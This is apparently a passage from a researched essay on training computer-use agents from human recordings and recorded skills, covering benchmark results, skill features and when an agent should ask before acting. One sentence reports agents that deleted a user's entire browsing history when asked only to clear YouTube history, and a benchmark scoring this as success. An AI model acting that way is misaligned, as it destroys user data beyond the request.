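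At AgentNet's prices, recording 5,000 tasks would cost about $4,400. The expert's corrections would add to this, but the repeated training would probably be the main expense.

### PC Agent-E: a person's route with a model's suggestions

He et al. trained an agent, PC Agent-E, using both kinds of teacher, people and a model. Two people recorded 312 Windows tasks in a day. They could discard a poor recording or rewrite the task description to match what they had done, and software filtered out faulty steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reconstructed the reason for each action, then suggested nine other actions for each recorded screen, each with its own reasoning. The human actions and the suggestions gave about 27,000 training examples.

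Here a person reaches the situations and a model supplies most of the labels, whereas in DAgger the learner reaches the situations and the teacher labels them. The next screen always comes from the human recording, so a bad suggestion from the model cannot cause errors in later steps.

He and colleagues tested the method on 141 Windows tasks.

| Training data | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original Qwen2.5-VL | 14.9 |
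| 312 human trajectories | 17.2 |
| 3,120 complete attempts by Claude | 26.2 |
| 312 human trajectories and 2,808 attempts by Claude | 26.9 |
| 312 human trajectories with Claude's suggestions at every step | 36.0 |

Training on the human recordings alone led to about three more completed tasks. Adding Claude's suggestions raised the gain to about 30, which was more than training on an equal number of complete attempts by Claude achieved. The routes people took therefore seem to have been valuable, even though copying their actions achieved little. PC Agent-E also scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (32.6%), but only by about five tasks.

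The suggestions can also reduce the effect of a mistake in the recording. Suppose the office worker's recording still includes her mistaken click on "Mileage". She visited the menu twice, so her two clicks and Claude's 18 suggestions give the agent 20 examples for that screen. If Claude suggests "Travel" all 18 times, only one example in 20 is wrong, and a policy that sees only the current screen will make the mistake 5% of the time, instead of 50% with her clicks alone.

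Claude's suggestions can outnumber the worker's correct action on an important exception in the same way. If the worker sets aside a claim because its receipt is too old, and Claude doesn't know the 90-day rule, all nine suggestions may be to submit it. The agent will then learn to submit such claims about 90% of the time. Nobody carries out the suggestions during data collection, so the finance department has no chance to refuse the claim and reveal the error.

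The recordings were also mostly short, with over 90% having 15 steps or fewer. When He and colleagues raised PC Agent-E's step limit from 30 to 50, its success rate fell from 36.0% to 31.4%. It often failed to detect that it had finished and went on to undo its own work.

### GroundCUA: experts who show where things are

The GroundCUA dataset, described in *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (Feizi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), uses human recordings for a narrower purpose. Trained annotators from a data-labelling company performed more than 10,000 tasks in 87 open-source applications. They then labelled almost every visible button, menu and icon in about 56,000 screenshots from these recordings, more than 3.5 million items in all.

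The resulting models learn to find the item an instruction describes, such as "the icon between Undo and Redo", but not to decide which step should come next. For complete tasks, o3 chose the steps and a small GroundCUA-trained model found where to click. Together they completed 50.6% of OSWorld-Verified tasks, compared with 23.0% for o3 alone.

The same model did better when trained on 100,000 examples from GroundCUA than on 100,000 from any of four other datasets. Feizi and colleagues attribute this to expert quality, but GroundCUA's screenshots also had far more labels and smaller items. The result supports careful labelling of realistic screens, but provides little evidence on whether experts demonstrate tasks better than beginners. An inefficient route would do little harm here, because the model learns from the screens and not from the order in which the person visited them.

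### From human recordings to machine attempts

By late 2026, recent open projects relied mainly on attempts by models. In *CUA-Lite*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide more than 30,000 desktop tasks with scripts that check the result. They had GPT-5.5 attempt such tasks and kept only the attempts that passed. Training on 5,000 of these attempts raised the score of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 22.6% to 44.8% on their copy of OSWorld. Training on the same attempts without GPT-5.5's reasoning raised it to only 37.2%. They then continued training with reinforcement learning, using the results of the scripts' checks as the reward.

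People still influence which tasks the models practise. *CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes examples of real work from tutorial videos, breaks them into reusable operations, and combines these into new tasks with their own checks. Models then attempt the tasks on virtual machines, returning to an earlier point when something goes wrong. Yu and colleagues consider human recordings high in quality but limited in coverage and too expensive to collect on a large scale. They report that their 27-billion-parameter agent scores 80.2% on OSWorld-Verified.

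It is harder to tell how much the leading commercial agents learned from recordings of people. Wang and colleagues complained in 2025 that the developers of the most capable systems kept their training data and methods secret. An open model that learns from GPT-5.5 may also indirectly learn from any human recordings used to train GPT-5.5, so the move to training on machine attempts does not prove that agents could have been trained without human recordings from the start.

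In this approach, the checking script largely replaces the demonstration as the specification of the task. A script can reject a common human mistake, but it can also accept work that any sensible person would reject. He et al. found that, on a task to clear YouTube history, a Windows benchmark gave full marks to agents that had deleted the entire browsing history.

### What OSWorld leaves out

OSWorld has the same weakness as any test that relies on scripts, and it covers only part of what people do on computers. Wang and colleagues report that most of its tasks need between 15 and 50 actions. The agent gets its instructions at the start, and the researchers can restore the virtual machine afterwards, so no mistake has lasting consequences. The tasks mostly use widely available software such as LibreOffice, Chrome and the image editor GIMP, rather than a company's own finance site.

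Zhou and colleagues also ran OSWorld 2.1, a newer and harder test with 108 tasks. These scores mostly come from one attempt per task, with the commercial models at medium reasoning effort and the Qwen model's reasoning switched off.

| Score (%) | OSWorld | OSWorld 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.7 | 63.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.1 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.1 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 59.2 | 2.4 |
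| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 27.5 | 0.5 |

Qwen3.8-27B looks fairly close to GPT-5.5 on the original test but completes almost no tasks on the harder one. A high OSWorld score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle longer or less familiar work, and so is the 45.0% that UI-TARS reached with ProCUA-SFT.

Neither score would show whether an agent follows a workplace's unwritten rules. A script for the expense claim might check the amount and the attached receipt, but it would check the receipt's date only if its author knew the 90-day rule.

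## Recorded skills: one demonstration as instructions for an AI agent

The OpenCUA agents trained on tens of thousands of recordings, but two commercial features from 2026, OpenAI's Record & Replay and Anthropic's Record a skill, use a single recording without any training. A person does a task once, and an AI agent turns the recording into a skill, which is a saved set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts. The agent reads the skill before it does the task again.

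### How the two features work

OpenAI's *Record & Replay*, a documentation page from June 2026, describes how a user can teach Codex a task, such as filing an expense, by demonstrating it once. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, which can also operate other software on a Mac. The user tells Codex her goal and which details will change from one use to the next, then performs the task. Codex observes her actions and the contents of the windows until she stops the recording. It then drafts a skill that sets out the steps, the information the agent will need, the kind of task the skill is for and a way to check that the task worked. She can ask Codex to refine the draft. OpenAI's forum announcement, *Introducing Record & Replay*, calls the result an "inspectable, editable skill".

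Anthropic's *How to create custom skills*, a help page from August 2026, describes a similar process in Cowork, a workspace in the Claude desktop app. Cowork records a video of the screen, the user's clicks and typing, and her voice unless she mutes the microphone. Recording stops after about ten minutes, and Claude works from what was recorded, even if she hadn't finished the task. It proposes either a new skill or changes to an existing one that overlaps with the recording. She can read the proposal before saving or dismissing it. Anthropic does not keep the video or audio, but a set of screenshots stays in the task until she deletes it.

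Both features worked only on Macs. OpenAI did not initially offer Record & Replay in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland. Anthropic offered Record a skill on its Pro, Max and Team plans, but not on its Free or Enterprise plans. *Work2Skill* (2026), a study of the same idea, cites both companies' pages on these features as they stood on 20 September 2026.

Neither company's page gives a success rate. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork learns new skills through screen recordings and voice-over explanations* reports that a saved skill can run directly when the same task comes up again, but this is a description of the feature, not a test.

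### Instructions instead of a program

A macro replays recorded clicks, and Eager generated a short program. A skill is mostly ordinary prose, much like CoScripter's plain-English scripts, but a general AI model interprets it. To use one in Codex, the worker starts a new conversation, names the skill and supplies whatever is different this time, such as the new receipt. Codex may then follow different steps from the ones she recorded. For example, if it has a plug-in for the finance site, it could file the claim without opening the menus she clicked.

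The agent chooses action a with probability

π_θ(a | x, o, d)

where x is the request, o is what the agent currently sees, d is the text of the skill, and θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training on AgentNet changed θ. Recording a skill changes only d. The worker can therefore remove a mistake by deleting a sentence, and the next run will start without it. Nobody can delete a habit from a model's weights so easily. On the other hand, she can't be sure how the model will interpret the sentences she keeps, and a newer model may interpret them differently.

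One recording still fits many procedures. SMARTedit kept all the candidates, but an agent that drafts a skill has to choose one to write down. The worker recorded a taxi fare, which leaves open whether the same steps apply to train tickets or hotels. Claude reads a description of at most 200 characters to decide when to use a skill. If the description is "File an expense claim", Claude may use the skill for a claim that belongs under "Mileage" and choose "Travel". Anthropic advises users to try several requests that should trigger the skill. Users would also benefit from trying a few requests that should not trigger it.

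### The expense claim as a skill

Suppose the worker records her taxi claim without saying anything. The instructions in the draft might read:

1. Open the finance site and choose "Travel".
2. Enter the amount on the receipt.
3. Convert the receipt to a PDF and upload it.
4. Press "Submit" and check that the site confirms the claim.

A good model would probably leave out the click on "Mileage", because she went straight back, and infer that the amount came from the receipt. But the draft still contains a conversion that the site no longer needs, and it lacks the date check. The table shows what could correct each fault, and adds the case of the clerk who thinks last year's £50 limit on dinners still applies.

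| Possible fault in the draft | What could correct it | Would the user notice it in review? |
|---|---|---|
| A detour through "Mileage" | Deleting the step | Probably, because it looks odd |
| The recorded amount on every claim | Saying beforehand that the amount varies | Yes, if the figure appears in the text |
| No check of the date | Explaining the 90-day rule aloud or adding it afterwards | Only if she thinks about what is missing |
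| An unnecessary PDF | Somebody who knows that the site accepts photographs | Probably not, because she always does it |
| Dinners cut to £50 | Somebody who knows the current limit | No, because she thinks it is right |

Narration is most useful for the date check, because the worker only has to mention the 90-day rule. Anthropic recommends this kind of remark, such as explaining why the user skips a step or how she chooses between two options. OpenAI suggests adding hidden preferences and decision points after the recording. But one person who replied to OpenAI's forum announcement pointed out that the audio is often just a list of where the speaker is clicking.

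Narration can also make a false belief more harmful. If the worker says "I'm converting this because the site won't take photographs", the agent may treat her habit as a requirement. But her remark also gives the agent a claim to check. If the upload page lists photographs among the accepted formats, the agent can notice the contradiction, which a silent recording would not reveal, and ask her about it.

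Review has a similar weakness, because the reviewer is usually the person who made the recording. A colleague might review the skill better, and Anthropic lets users share their skills, but sharing also spreads mistakes. In the earlier example, seventy of a hundred colleagues converted their receipts out of habit. If all hundred adopt this worker's skill without reading it, the other thirty will start converting theirs too.

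### What people notice when they review a workflow

Li, Ning and colleagues (2025) observed people checking and editing drafts of this kind in *Alloy*, a browser extension that turns recorded browsing into a chart of subtasks, each with written instructions for an AI agent. Users can rewrite the instructions and add, delete or reorder subtasks. To reuse the chart, they type in how the new task differs. One model replaces the recorded details with placeholders, and another fills in the placeholders to suit the new request.

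Twelve people aged 20 to 24 took part, and 11 had used web agents before. Each did three tasks: writing social media posts, planning a weekend trip and researching changes in US visa policy. They did one task by demonstrating it in Alloy, one by building the chart by hand and one by prompting a single agent in words.

| Method | Satisfied with the first result |
|---|---|
| Demonstration in Alloy | 9 of 12 |
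| Chart built by hand | 10 of 12 |
| Prompt | 7 of 12 |

Li and colleagues conclude that Alloy outperformed both alternatives, but these results don't show that it beat the handmade charts, and it led prompting by two people. The ratings favour Alloy more clearly. On the two harder tasks, participants rated their overall experience at 6.13 out of 7 with Alloy and 4.00 with prompting. Participants also judged the results themselves, so anyone who overlooked a mistake would have counted as satisfied.

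Alloy updated its chart during the demonstrations, but only two of the 12 users noticed. Before the workflow ran, one user saw that Alloy had put independent subtasks in sequence and rearranged them to run at the same time. Another didn't notice that the agent had used the wrong departure details until they appeared in the finished travel plan. A travel plan is easy to correct, but a wrong expense claim would already have gone to the finance department.

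All 12 participants adapted their workflow to a similar task, such as a trip to a different city, within two attempts. They were demonstrating everyday web tasks for their own use, and several said they had started without a complete plan. Li and colleagues did not plant any mistakes in the demonstrations, so the study doesn't measure what share of mistakes people would miss. Alloy also cannot represent a condition in its chart, so the worker would have to write the 90-day rule into the instructions for one of the subtasks.

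### Headings help, and recorded values can mislead

*How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (Xing, Lin and Lieberman, 2026) tested whether the layout of recorded actions affects how well an agent follows them. Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 85 tasks in Google Slides with no demonstration, with a flat list of actions, and with the same actions grouped under headings such as "Open text box tool". It tried each task three times in each condition and passed if it succeeded at least twice.

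On 43 vague requests, such as "make this slide look more professional", the pass rate was 76.7% without a demonstration, 86.0% with a flat list and 90.7% with headings. On 42 precise requests, every version scored between 85.7% and 88.1%. This suggests a demonstration helps when the request leaves something out, which is the situation these products are meant for.

The paper's statistically significant result compares headings with no demonstration, not with flat lists, despite the subtitle "Hierarchical Structure Beats Flat Action Logs". Headings and flat lists led to different outcomes on only two of the vague tasks. Headings did better both times, which would happen a quarter of the time if each were a coin toss. In one of these tasks, the agent had to make a title and subtitle match. The flat list mixed the steps for the two, and the agent confused them, although it could do the task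 without a demonstration.

More important for reuse, on two of the precise tasks the agent succeeded all three times without a demonstration and failed every time with one, whatever the layout. The recordings contained positions or colours that did not suit the task, and these apparently misled the agent even though the request was clear and it knew how to carry it out. It also had to write its whole plan before seeing any result, so it could not notice and correct the problem.

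A figure of £23 left in the expense skill could do the same to a claim for £31. One of the layouts in the experiment, in which software automatically labelled task-specific values as changeable, also failed on these two tasks. A user who explains in her own words what will vary, as OpenAI advises, might do better, but the experiment did not test this.

### Reusing a skill when the details change

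*Work2Skill* measures reuse on a larger scale. Its recorder captures the screen, mouse and keyboard input, and the names of buttons and fields where the software provides them. People recorded 350 computer tasks, and an AI agent wrote skills from each recording, returning to the video when something was unclear. The agent was instructed to treat recordings as "fallible evidence" and not to assume that the end of a recording meant success.

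The researchers then changed the details of 64 of the tasks while keeping the same application. In one task, they changed the destination, date and seat preference for a flight. Each model wrote skills from the original recordings and used them on both the original and the changed tasks.

| Tasks completed in full (%) | Recorded task, no skill | Recorded task, with skill | Changed task, no skill | Changed task, with skill |
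|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.4 | 48.4 | 37.5 | 46.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.2 | 50.0 | 45.3 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.4 | 20.3 | 12.5 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.3 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 12.5 |

On the changed tasks, the skills added four to six full completions out of 64 for every model. GPT-5.5 gained much less than on the recorded tasks, mainly because it did better on the changed tasks without a skill. Its success rate with a skill was almost the same on both. The best model with a skill still left almost half of the changed tasks incomplete.

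The quality of a skill also depends on which model writes it. GPT-5.5 completed 39.1% of the recorded tasks using skills written by the small Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 48.4% using its own. The recordings were the same, so a good demonstration can still produce a poor skill. Removing the screenshots, control names or keystrokes from the recordings also reduced GPT-5.5's success rate, by 14 to 22 percentage points.

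The researchers discarded any recording that left out a key operation or ended in the wrong state. This makes sense for comparing ways of writing skills, but it removes many of the mistakes an imperfect teacher would make. We therefore don't know how well the warning about fallible evidence works when the evidence is wrong.

### An agent trained to question the demonstration

In *UI-Mate*, the Tencent Hy Frontier Team (2026) trained an agent to use demonstrations without copying them blindly. Training built this general ability into the model's weights, but the agent still reads each new demonstration only as text.

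Tencent's software divides a recording into subtasks, each with a goal and a condition that the agent can check on the screen. The agent sees a list of all the subtasks but detailed steps only for the current one, and it moves on when the screen meets the condition. Most of the agent's training examples paired a demonstration with a screen that matched it. In others, some steps did not fit or the whole demonstration was irrelevant, so the agent had to learn to rely on the screen. The team also omitted minor actions, such as closing a pop-up, from the training demonstrations so that the agent had to work them out.

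| Average score (%), with credit for partial completion | No demonstration | One demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks from OSWorld | 40.3 | 65.8 |
| 33 office tasks across several applications | 67.9 | 81.1 |
| 10 very long tasks, mostly building games | 76.8 | 81.2 |

The team chose OSWorld tasks that UI-Mate had failed and a stronger agent could do, so the gain in that row is probably larger than usual. Scores rose on 18 of those tasks, stayed the same on eight and fell on four. On the office tasks, the share completed in full rose from 17.2% to 35.4%.

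In every row, the demonstration showed the same task UI-Mate then had to do. Most of the demonstrations came from a stronger agent, and people then finished anything it couldn't do and cut out its detours. The team describes the demonstrations for the ten longest tasks as human recordings. These results therefore show how much a clean demonstration can help, but they give little evidence about learning from an ordinary person's first attempt.

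The team also collected 45 human recordings of tasks related to, but different from, the target task, and tried ten of them in a pilot. The recordings helped on balance when the demonstrated steps were matched to the number of items in the new task by repeating part of the demonstration, but performance was too unstable to report as a main result. Eager automatically made a simple version of this generalisation in 1991, though only for very regular tasks in one program.

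One of the team's examples shows how a recording can teach a check. UI-Mate had to fill in a visa form using financial documents. The demonstration included enlarging the documents and comparing the figures before submitting. With this guidance, UI-Mate detected that a $12,000 certificate did not meet an $18,000 requirement, and found the right certificate. Without it, UI-Mate misread the documents and uploaded the $12,000 certificate. This check involved visible actions, unlike the office worker's glance at the date on her receipt.

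The four studies tested recordings that were mostly good and tasks that were mostly close to the recorded ones.

| | Who gave the demonstrations | Flawed recordings | How far the new task was from the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Twelve young adults doing everyday web tasks | None planted | A similar task with different details |
| Xing and colleagues | Users whose skill the paper does not grade; the team verified the recordings | None planted, but two had values that did not fit | Mostly the same task |
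| *Work2Skill* | People whose recordings passed a check for success | Discarded | The same task, or new details in the same application |
| *UI-Mate* | Mostly a stronger agent, with editing by people | Cleaned up | The same task, plus a pilot with ten related tasks |

None of the studies tested Record & Replay or Record a skill, and none included spoken explanations. The best evidence for narration is indirect. In *Watch and Learn*, guessed reasons brought a small gain, and a person's real reasons should help at least as much if they are correct.

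### When to adapt, ask or stop

OpenAI advises users to record workflows with stable steps and clear success criteria. The expense claim has fairly stable steps, but its success criterion is less clear than it looks, because the site confirms a claim immediately and the finance department may refuse it a week later. A skill that ends with "check that the site confirms the claim" would report success even for a claim that the department later refuses.

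If only the screen has changed, the agent should usually adapt. If the finance site moves "Travel" to another menu, for example, the agent can look for it because the skill refers to the option by name. Adapting is riskier when the site asks for new information, such as whether a client shared the taxi. The agent can easily find the box to tick, but neither the recording nor the skill contains the answer. It should look for reliable evidence and ask the worker if it finds none, because a guess could put a false statement in her name. The four tasks on which UI-Mate did worse show that even an agent trained to give the screen priority over the demonstration can follow a demonstration when it shouldn't.

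A change in the data can be harder to detect. A receipt from four months ago goes through the same menus as one from yesterday, and an agent that follows the silent draft correctly will submit it. If the worker has explained the 90-day rule, the agent can stop and tell her why. If she hasn't, it might still ask, because a general model has learned that many employers set deadlines for expenses. Eager had no such knowledge. But the agent would have to suspect a rule that nobody has mentioned, and answering questions about every possible rule would soon be more work for her than filing the claim.

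A claim for a £2,000 flight may need the same clicks as one for a £20 taxi, and a recording doesn't show how much a mistake matters. Under Horvitz's act-or-ask rule, with the values used earlier, an agent should act without asking only if its chance of being right is above 87.5%. The best result on *Work2Skill*'s changed tasks was 54.7%. If we take that as a rough estimate of the chance that a claim is correct, submitting it without asking has an expected value of −1.3, compared with 3.9 for asking first. Expense claims may be easier than those tasks, but the success rate would have to be much higher before it made sense to submit them without asking.

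The agent can open the form, enter the amount and attach the receipt without asking, because the worker can undo all of this. It should then stop before "Submit". She could arrange this by adding one sentence to the skill, asking to see the completed claim first. An example in *Work2Skill* shows that such instructions about order can work. The task was to book a restaurant after dealing with three alternatives, and the skill's instructions left the final confirmation until after that. GPT-5.5 met all eight requirements with this skill, but scored only 55 out of 100 with guidance that two earlier methods had produced from the same recording.

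Neither company's page gives a rule for when the agent should stop or ask during a replay, though the products may have other safeguards. The research doesn't measure this well either. A benchmark that scores only the finished work gives no credit for stopping to ask a good question. The visa task originally required the agent to consult the user, but the Tencent team removed that requirement from its version.

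How well stopping before submission works also depends on what the user knows. The worker would notice a wrong amount or a missing receipt, but the clerk would approve a £60 dinner that the agent had reduced to £50.
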